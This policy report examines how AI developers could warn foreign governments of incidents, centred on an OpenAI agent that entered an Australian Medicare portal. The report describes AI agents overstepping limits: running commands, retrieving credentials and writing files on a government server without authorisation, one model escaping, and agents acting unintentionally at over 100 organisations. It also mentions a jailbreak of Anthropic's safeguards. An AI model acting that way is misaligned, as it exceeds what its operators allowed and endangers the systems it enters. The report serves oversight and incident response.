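OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, in an inbox that Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked once a day. The agency has a security operations centre that is staffed around the clock, but the team did not find the email until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. With daily checks, the team should have found it within 24 hours, so they either missed it on Thursday or did not check the inbox that day.

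After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team began to test whether the flaw existed, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Repairs were under way the same day. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, and Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also handles national cybersecurity.

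The news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, even though the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. During those 12 days, the agency was searching its server for traces of something that OpenAI's staff could have described to it.

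The wording of the email may have contributed to the slow start. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the email arrived in an inbox for such reports. Security teams receive many of these, often from strangers and often mistaken, so it is sensible to check them before alerting a minister. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had already used the flaw to get in. An opening line such as "our AI system entered your server on 19 June" would have been harder to treat as routine.

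The text messages show that once senior staff knew about the breach, some worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. The two sides seem to have had no agreement about who would speak first. Albanese told the public on 24 September. Smalley and Greig note that OpenAI had published nothing about the Medicare case until then.

### Whether it was a hack

Albanese called the access a hack and said the model "didn't accept no for an answer". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found a more innocent explanation for some of what happened. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, an upgrade in March 2025 had opened the portal to guests, and the site's code sent visitors' queries through a route that needed no login. The agent may therefore have used a route open to everyone. The internal file names Albanese mentioned may already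 have been public. The files the model supposedly wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had generated for every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that nobody could yet be sure whether the access amounted to a hack.

OpenAI's own statements count against the most innocent version of events. Guest access could explain why the agent needed no password, but not why it ran commands on the server or retrieved credentials. In the email, OpenAI described a small test file that the model created and then read back, which does not sound like a chart. The company had an incentive to describe the event mildly, so its admissions deserve some weight. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to".

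It is still unclear what the model wrote to the server. Albanese referred to data written to a database, while OpenAI referred to files. Neither the company nor the government has released the agent's activity logs. The government is investigating whether the access broke Australian law, and no finding that it did has been published.

The dispute matters for future warnings because of the threshold OpenAI applied to the Institute of Health and Welfare. If a company doesn't have to report access that looks public, OpenAI might have been able to justify not reporting the Medicare case either, by interpreting "public" broadly enough to include the portal's guest access. Services Australia would then probably not have found out about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

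### Whether Washington knew

It is unclear whether the US government knew about the Medicare access before Albanese's announcement, or whether it told the Australian government anything. OpenAI warned US federal agencies about its agents, but it is unclear whether it mentioned Australia.

According to the tabled documents, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity offices learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. If American officials had sent a warning earlier, it must have gone to another part of the Australian government that didn't pass it on. The most likely recipient would have been the Signals Directorate, which works closely with the US National Security Agency as part of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

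The US government could have told Australia only if it knew itself, and in that case one call on a line the two countries use all the time would have been enough.

### What a relay or a reporting duty would have changed

Neither arrangement would have shortened the first stage, because a company cannot pass on something it has not noticed, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have started in June. Better monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and called staff to review it urgently. This is plausible, given how quickly those systems raised an alert about the escape of 20 September.

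A reporting duty would have helped most in the second stage. With a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. Even if it had used the same inbox and the agency had taken just as long, the prime minister's office would have known by 24 August instead of 19 September.

However, the existing laws would probably not have produced that result. Nobody was hurt, so the incident fell far below California's thresholds. The EU's duty applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI had never released this one. A duty that covered this case would have to include internal models and incidents without injuries, and name an Australian office as the recipient.

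A relay might have shortened or lengthened the second stage. OpenAI's staff already worked with CAISI and might have shared an incomplete finding more readily with people they knew than with a foreign agency. But they might have wanted a complete account before speaking to their own government too. In that case, at OpenAI's pace, American officials would not have received the message until September, and would then have needed time to review it.

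The relay's advantage is in the third and fourth stages. A message from the National Security Agency to the Signals Directorate would not have waited for a daily inbox check, and the directorate would have known which senior officials to tell. A relay could also have brought together the federal and state cases, whereas OpenAI wrote to each body separately. But it could have saved at most the nine days between the email and the warning reaching the prime minister's office, minus the time American officials took. A named Australian contact with a telephone number would have saved nearly as much time without involving Washington.

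Services Australia's technicians would still have had to test and repair the flaw. They did this fairly quickly once they started, and began repairs before the flaw was fully confirmed. The 12-day delay before anyone called OpenAI is harder to fix with a rule about companies, because a reporting law can make a developer send a warning and offer help, but the agency still has to take up the offer.

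### The apology and the inquiry

After the announcement, Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern", according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). His government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and began a rapid review of its IT and cybersecurity. The Department of Home Affairs told agencies to take stock of their old computer systems. Parliament's joint committee on AI also took up the case.

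OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time. It offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. It also promised to set up its own Australian taskforce, which it expected to finish its work by the end of the year, and said it would work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents.

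The head of the parliamentary inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly. OpenAI was also searching its test records back to November 2025, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

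Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". But Anthropic had found its own models' earlier intrusions only by searching old records, so prompt notice would also have depended on detecting the intrusion quickly.

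Kwon made promises about how OpenAI will behave, but they do not amount to a new contact arrangement. He spoke of using "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government would hear of an incident, but the reports of the hearing mention no agreed office or telephone number for future incidents. OpenAI will need many such contacts, because by the time of the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents.

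### The law planned for 2027

The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one. Information Age reports that the Medicare case has also strengthened the government's argument for dedicated AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027. Ministers have not decided whether that law will include the reporting duty or what the duty would cover.

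The companies' support is probably sincere, because a clear rule would spare them another hearing like this one. But it is also easy to support a rule before anyone has written the thresholds for reporting. OpenAI may support a duty to report break-ins and still object to one that covers every failed attempt by an agent to get past an access control. The Institute of Health and Welfare case would be a good test of any draft bill. A bill that would have let OpenAI wait until 24 September to tell the institute would leave the company to decide what Australia needs to know.

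Such a law would do less to reduce delays inside the government. Lawmakers could require agencies to pass on a developer's warning within hours, as China does for some network incidents, or name a single national office to receive all such warnings. Under either rule, the speed of the government's response would no longer depend on how often one agency checks its inbox.

### An easy case

Almost everything about this case made a direct warning easier than usual. The portal held statistics, the agent seems to have left no lasting damage, and a nine-day delay in Canberra caused little more than embarrassment. If the agent had been changing medical payments, even the 36 hours before anyone read the email could have been serious.

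OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to make amends. Pearlman writes that the Australian government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and that the companies hope the public will accept data centres and research labs there. In an August poll, before the breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians already saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. OpenAI might have sent the same email to a small country where it had no plans to invest, but without a visit from its chief strategy officer.

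Above all, Australia is an American ally, so its officials could accept that the access was an accident without first ruling out an American intelligence operation. The public argument was about the delay and the word "hack". Chinese officials who found the same email in a health ministry's public inbox might have thought it was a hoax or a cover story.

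## Proposals for standing lines between companies and foreign governments

OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare portal without having agreed beforehand whom to write to, what to report or who would tell the public. A standing line would settle these points in advance. The company and the government would each name contacts who answer at any hour, and would agree on how callers prove their identity and which events justify a call. The main designs differ in who makes the call and who else hears it.

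### Four designs

| Design | Who calls whom | What the message contains | Who else learns of it at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line | The developer's security officer calls a duty officer at the foreign agency | What the model did, whether it is still running, what to change or disconnect | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to tell them |
| Copied warning | The same | The same, with a note that the home government has a copy | The developer's home government |
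| Joined call | A home government official calls a foreign counterpart, with the developer's engineers on the line | An official statement, then the engineers' answers to technical questions | Nobody outside the call, which both governments control |
| Shared body | The developer files a report with the body's duty desk, which contacts the affected states | A standard report, without trade secrets where possible | The body's staff, and other members if the desk alerts them |

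Suppose again that agents running on an American developer's model have burnt out the pumps of a water utility in a country with no AI law, and that the developer's engineers discover this at 9:00. With a direct line, one of them could be talking to that country's cybersecurity agency before 10:00. The agency's technicians could ask whether the agents still had access and get an answer in the same call. The US government would find out whenever the company chose to tell it. If the country's foreign minister accused the United States of sabotage at noon, American diplomats might deny knowing about an incident that the company had already explained to the minister's own government.

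A copied warning avoids that embarrassment and takes hardly any longer. The developer sends the same text to CAISI, which can correct a mistake or find out whether any American agency was involved. Unlike a relayed warning, the message does not wait for approval. Any agreement would have to state this plainly, because an official who receives a copy may well ask the company to hold the message for review, and the company needs to know whether that is an order.

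A joined call starts as slowly as a relay because officials decide when to make it, but it is much faster once it begins. In the earlier example of a warning to Beijing, one question and its answer took 24 hours to travel through the intermediaries. With an engineer on the line, the same exchange would take a few minutes plus the interpreter's time. Officials would probably have barred the engineer from discussing some subjects, such as unreleased models.

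A shared body suits incidents with many victims. With direct lines, OpenAI would have needed a good contact at each of the 100 or more organisations it told about its agents in 2026. A shared body would keep one list of contacts, and the developer would file one report. The body could also match a utility's report of ruined pumps with a developer's report of agents that had gone beyond their instructions. But it would be another intermediary, and members would have to agree on who would fund and staff it.

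The affected state often notices the harm first, so it must also be able to use the line to reach the company. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must watch for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A foreign ministry could use that route, but a report sent through a web form might be left waiting, as OpenAI's email was in Canberra.

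### Existing ties with Canada, Britain and Glasswing members

The nearest thing to a direct line that a developer has publicly promised is between OpenAI and the Canadian police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI closed it, but the company did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI found that the person had opened a second account.

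Canadian ministers met OpenAI in February 2026. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised Canada's AI minister direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI had also loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, and said it would now refer the account it had closed in June 2025.

The change in criteria would have helped in June 2025, but the new contacts would not have, because OpenAI had decided that there was nothing to report. Similarly, a company with a good government contact can still lose weeks deciding whether to report an AI incident.

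The Canadian arrangement is for urgent messages about people who may be planning violence. O'Leary's letter did not mention agents that break into servers. If one of OpenAI's agents got into a Canadian government database, a police officer who handles threats of violence might be the wrong person to call. Extending the arrangement to Canada's national cybersecurity team would be a small step, and the ministers who asked for the original contacts could request it.

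Britain's ties with developers are closer but less suited to urgent warnings. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and both companies let the UK AI Security Institute test their models, often before release. These arrangements are voluntary. The institute often reports faults to the companies. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The published memorandums set no deadline or procedure for the companies to warn Britain of an incident.

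An institute that tests a company's models knows which engineer to call and would understand the answer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), calls on governments to give such institutes a formal role in crisis response. It describes the international network of institutes as the most viable home for cross-border rapid-response teams. For now, an urgent call from a developer to the British institute would depend on personal contacts.

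In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

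Glasswing may prevent some incidents, and it presumably gives Anthropic a contact at each participant. But it was not set up to notify governments of incidents, and it does not reach most countries. Access also depends on the US government, which showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models with an export order.

Anthropic can refuse a Chinese institution access to Mythos and still warn it, for example, that someone has stolen its passwords. Access would give the institution a tool that could find flaws in other people's systems as well as its own, which a warning would not.

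### What the companies asked the United Nations for

On 23 September 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (Open Magazine, 2026) describes the alert system as mechanisms for reporting serious AI incidents.

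It is odd to put verification before alerts. Verifying what another country's laboratories are doing is among the hardest problems in AI arms control, while an alert system needs little more than a list of contacts and some agreed thresholds. States that waited for verification might go years without an alert system.

Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure governmental and private channels for sharing information about safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the private channels would connect companies with each other or with foreign governments. Altman spoke within a day of the announcement in Canberra that OpenAI had taken weeks to report the Medicare breach.

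Delangue reminded the council that American safeguards had hampered Hugging Face's defence in July. Delangue was less interested in channels, and thought the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI.

The American government was unenthusiastic. KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that worries about controlling AI were no reason for a new global governance structure. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident channel to China three days earlier. Washington seems to object more to new institutions than to lines of communication, so a copied warning or a joined call would be easier for it to accept than a shared body run by the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the UK would make control of AI central to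 its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, so the companies' requests may be considered again there.

In May, OpenAI had supported a larger idea, a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, lists safety benchmarks, policies for high-risk uses, and information sharing on risks and vulnerabilities among the body's tasks. The members would be governments. The article does not describe how a company would send the body a warning, or whether anyone would be on duty at night to receive it.

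China has since launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. If an American-led body were also created, a warning from a US developer to a member of the Chinese body would have to pass between the two organizations. A duty desk at each body could relay it by telephone if their governments allowed it.

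### How other industries share warnings

Nuclear power has the best-established information exchange between companies. Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station belongs to it, including those in Russia, China and the United States. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator sends a report to one of the association's regional centres, where staff check it and add it to a members-only database. If the event holds a lesson for others, the association sends all members an account of it with recommendations. Teams of engineers from other companies also visit plants and give the operator a confidential review.

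Confidentiality makes operators more candid, because an engineer can admit a mistake without it becoming public. It also prevents the public from seeing which operators ignore the advice. The system exists mainly for learning, and reports may arrive weeks after an event. Governments are responsible for warning other countries of a dangerous radioactive release, under the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. As a partial exception, the association's Moscow centre set up a crisis centre through which operators of one family of Soviet-designed reactors can alert and help each other.

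AI developers would find it harder than nuclear operators do to share candid incident reports across borders. Power stations in Ohio and Guangdong do not compete for customers, but OpenAI and Moonshot sell similar products to some of the same people. An honest report on why an unreleased model escaped might also reveal to a competitor how the developer trained it. The nuclear industry's approach therefore seems better suited to reviews after an incident, when there is time to remove such details, than to the first call.

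Software security offers a better model for that call. Most countries have a national computer emergency team, which collects reports of attacks and flaws and helps organisations respond. The first such team started at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers. When someone reports a flaw, the team usually works with the software company as follows:

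1. The team contacts the company's security staff, and together they establish whether the flaw is real.
2. The company prepares a repair while the team keeps the details secret.
3. They agree on a date for publication. The Carnegie Mellon team normally publishes after 45 days even if the company has no repair ready, which discourages stalling.
4. The company releases the repair, and national teams tell organisations in their own countries to install it.

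If attackers are already using a flaw, the teams shorten this procedure and send each other the addresses and other traces that identify the attack. Many of these teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, founded in 1990, which also admits companies' security teams. A company can look up a foreign country's national team and write to it directly, without asking either foreign ministry. Such direct warnings are routine in software security, and a developer could already use this network for AI incidents. Australia's national team takes reports around the clock, so it would have been a better contact for OpenAI than the inbox the company chose.

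These contacts can also work between rivals. The national computer incident response teams of China, Japan and South Korea agreed in 2011 to cooperate, though their governments often quarrel. The teams share facts that both sides can use and that are unlikely to offend, such as the address of an infected machine.

In an AI incident, emergency teams would be limited by how little they know about the models. They can pass on a list of stolen passwords, but most could not judge a developer's claim that an agent had acted on its own. A team based alongside an AI institute could do both.

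The AI industry has its own information exchange, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on risks to public safety and national security. The agreement covers weaknesses such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or steal a model, and new capabilities that cause concern.

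The companies share this information with each other, but the announcement did not oblige them to warn a foreign government or a victim outside the forum. Hugging Face was not one of the six members, so the agreement would not have required OpenAI to tell it about the July break-in. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building emergency channels into existing industry bodies, and the forum is an obvious candidate. They also want companies to share more information, but only where it has no national security or competition implications. In an emergency, that exception would exclude much of the information an affected state needs.

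No Chinese developer is publicly known to take part in a comparable exchange with foreign companies or governments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, including one to work towards information sharing. Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, signed domestic commitments later that year. Chinese and Western scientists also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Wilkinson and colleagues cite as evidence that experts can agree on risks when their governments do not. None of these arrangements has a duty desk. China's nuclear operators and its national emergency team belong to working international exchanges, so a general Chinese refusal to join them probably does not explain the gap.

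### Arguments for direct lines, with the replies

Supporters of direct lines usually argue first that they save time. A call from a developer to the affected state skips the handovers that took 12 hours in the Beijing example. Sceptics can reply that most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI sent anything, when a direct line would have made no difference. The line would help more if it came with a threshold for using it. If engineers knew that any unauthorised access to a government system required a call the same day, they would not need a meeting to decide whether to make one.

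Engineers also describe their company's model more accurately than diplomats do, but they are describing their own company's mistake, and nobody else on the line can check what they say. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, included a mistaken statement about credentials. A diplomat would have forwarded it, while an institute that had tested the model might have asked how thoroughly OpenAI had looked.

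The best reason to have a second line is that governments sometimes stop talking, as Beijing did after the Hainan collision. A technical contact might still answer, but might also be under orders not to. The private line would be useful mainly in the first hours of a crisis, before senior officials thought to close it.

### Objections to direct lines

One worry is that a company talking to a foreign government during a crisis might engage in private diplomacy by promising compensation, criticising its own government or asking the other side not to retaliate. It might do so to protect its business, for example to keep the permits for a data centre in the affected country. A reasonable answer is to follow the usual practice of emergency teams, which send facts and requests for technical action and leave others to assign blame. A message template with no field for opinions would help executives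 under pressure to do the same.

A foreign government may not know who can speak for the company or how far it can rely on that person's promises. A security officer might tell the affected state that the model is off while another team is still running a copy. Each company could name the few people who may use the line and give them the power to halt a model, or at least direct contact with someone who has that power.

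The recipient may also mistake the company's message for an official one. If an American developer told a Chinese ministry, "We have stopped the operation", officials there might not know whether "we" meant the company or the US government. The message should therefore begin by naming the company and stating that it does not speak for the government. A warning copied to the US government can also include the phone number of an American official who will confirm that it is genuine. Forgery is another danger, since voices are now easy to imitate. Emergency teams have long exchanged digital keys in advance so that they can check who signed a message, and developers could do the same.

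Leaks are harder to prevent. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software at about the time the company was giving security firms advance notice of them. Microsoft investigated whether a member of its early-warning programme had leaked the details, though nobody has publicly shown that one did. The company then stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead receive a written description at the same time as the public fix. A developer could likewise send each recipient only what it needed to protect itself. A ministry needs the list of its stolen passwords, but it does not need to know how an agent stole them, at least until others have had time to fix the same weakness.

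Commercial motives affect all of these proposals. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the requirements of the safety regime that the two propose. A developer could also use a private line to a minister's office to sell its products. It might call the governments of large markets promptly and make those of small markets wait.

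Relaying warnings through a company's own government does not remove the problem, because the company has the same motives when it reports there. It would help to connect the line to a technical duty desk instead of a minister, and to publish the time of each warning afterwards. If, for example, OpenAI had warned Canada within a day and Paraguay after a month, Paraguay could see the delay and complain.

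### Legal limits

The US law people mention first is the Logan Act of 1799. It forbids Americans to deal with a foreign government without authority if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US government measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors have brought two known indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction.

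A company that tells a foreign government "our agent is in your server, so change these passwords" is hardly doing what the Logan Act prohibits. Asking that government not to blame Washington comes closer, because it is an attempt to influence a foreign government in what may already be a dispute. The risk of prosecution is small, but a cautious lawyer could still delay the call by a day. The Act covers only people who lack the government's authority, so Washington could remove the doubt by issuing a standing letter that permits factual warnings.

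Competition law has attracted much more attention in 2026, mainly over a separate question, whether developers may agree to slow down together. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for them to do so and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

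Some senators had tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

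Antitrust law has very little bearing on warnings, because a developer that tells a foreign government about its own model's behaviour is not agreeing on anything with a competitor. The question arises only in a shared body where rival developers read each other's reports and might learn about unreleased products or launch dates. Even there, a lawyer at the firm V&E thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI incidents would probably be enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still open in November, over whether such cooperation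 needs clearer guidance. Until guidance is issued, a company with a lawsuit pending may have a lawyer read every report before it goes to a competitor.

Export rules can restrict what a warning includes. Under American rules, giving a foreigner controlled technical information, even by telephone, counts as an export. The controls on intrusion software make an exception for "cyber incident response", which covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it. A warning with addresses, stolen passwords and a description of the flaw should usually qualify, but a copy of the model would not. Under separate sanctions rules, a developer might need a licence from the US Treasury to help an Iranian ministry repair a server.

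Export controls can also affect membership in international bodies. In 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams suspended the Chinese company Huawei after the United States put it on an export blacklist, because the forum feared that sharing technical information with Huawei would break the rules. A body for AI incidents would need a clear exemption before it opened, or it could lose its Chinese members during a crisis.

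Chinese law creates a similar difficulty. Rules from 2021 forbid people who find unpublished software flaws from sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Moonshot model used such a flaw to break into an American hospital's systems, Moonshot could apparently report the flaw to the software's maker but not to the US government. It might still be able to warn the hospital of the intrusion without explaining how it happened.

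If a customer caused the incident, privacy law also limits what a developer can share. American law restricts what communications providers may disclose to foreign governments about the content of users' messages, and it is unsettled how far this covers prompts to an AI model. Developers can mostly avoid the problem in a first warning by describing what the model did without saying who asked for it.

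### Lines to allies

The case for the copied warning is strongest between allies. The affected state gets the facts from the people who have them and can call an American official it knows to confirm them. A mistaken or duplicate message does little harm. A direct line would also give European officials a source other than American intelligence agencies.

Most of what a standing line needs already exists. OpenAI has promised Canada contacts with police, Britain has an institute that tests the models, and nearly every ally has an emergency team that works at night. Someone would still have to write down which of these a developer should call, and the company and the government would have to agree on how long to wait before either speaks publicly. The length of that wait caused anxiety in the Australian government.

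Many countries are neither allies nor rivals of the United States, and for them a shared body makes more sense. A developer is unlikely to negotiate separate lines with well over a hundred governments, and a small state that asks for one is unlikely to get much attention. These countries may distrust a body that Washington leads. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny other countries technology, as Roytburg reports. Such countries could more easily join a body that only passed on warnings and had no say over who could buy chips or models. Until such a body exists, a developer can write to a country's national emergency team and send CAISI a copy.

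### Lines to rivals

If an American developer called a Chinese ministry directly, officials might not believe the caller, and the company would worry about export rules and hostile questions in Congress.

A call that includes both an American official and an engineer from the developer suits this case better. The official can state that the United States ordered no operation, and the engineer can then explain what the model did and whether it is still running. Chinese technicians should take the call, since an engineer's answers are of little use to a diplomat who has to write them down and forward them. If a model from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot harmed Americans, a Chinese official would make the same kind of call to the United States, and Beijing would decide whether the company's engineers could speak.

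The design fails if either government declines to place the call. The emergency teams offer a modest fallback. A developer could send China's national team the addresses involved and a list of accounts to close, and copy CAISI. The message would not settle who was to blame, but it would let technicians start work. If lives were in immediate danger, few people would defend a rule that made the developer wait for a diplomat.

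Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said that it would allow company engineers on the channel the two agreed to create. They could test with little effort whether the arrangement is acceptable by holding a practice call about an invented incident, with one engineer from each country taking part.

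## When a company and its home government disagree

Neither Washington nor Beijing has to let company engineers join a call about an incident, and the companies may not want to join one. A developer may want to warn a foreign state while its own government wants silence, or the government may want to share details that the company considers proprietary. The table lists the questions they could disagree on and which side would likely prevail in the United States.

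| Question | Who usually prevails | How |
|---|---|---|
| Did an incident happen? | The company, until evidence turns up elsewhere | The company holds the logs. Officials can demand them, but they first need a reason to look. |
| How serious is it? | The government, if it wants to act | Officials can issue an order based on their own assessment. The company can only publish its tests and argue. |
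| Should anyone warn another state? | Whoever wants to send the warning | Either can make the call. The government needs a legal order to stop the company, and the company can obstruct the government only by withholding facts. |
| What should the warning reveal? | The company until it hands over the details, then mostly the government | Officials cannot pass on what they do not have. |
| Who is to blame? | Neither | Each can publish its own version, and the foreign state decides which to believe. |
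| Must the company withdraw a model? | The government | Officials can threaten penalties. This stops working once the weights are public. |

### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards was and whether it justified a withdrawal. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and senior officials heard about it.

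At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its American offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

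The two sides disagreed about what the problem was. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo notes that he did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic believed the jailbreak was the real reason, and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

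Anthropic obeyed and objected publicly the same day. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tried the technique on other models. All of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company ran these tests itself, and they do not address the fear that a foreign military might use Mythos, but they are better evidence than anything the government published.

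The government's assessment took effect within hours, and Anthropic needed 18 days to reverse it. Better evidence did not settle the dispute. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless requests than before. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them more early access to its models.

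Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the user never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department's published opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

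An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department therefore had no guaranteed chance to explain how the order would affect allies.

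### How far access to Mythos returned

Accounts differ on whether Mythos came back because the legal restriction ended well before some foreign users got access.

- **26 June:** Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls remained for everyone else. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.
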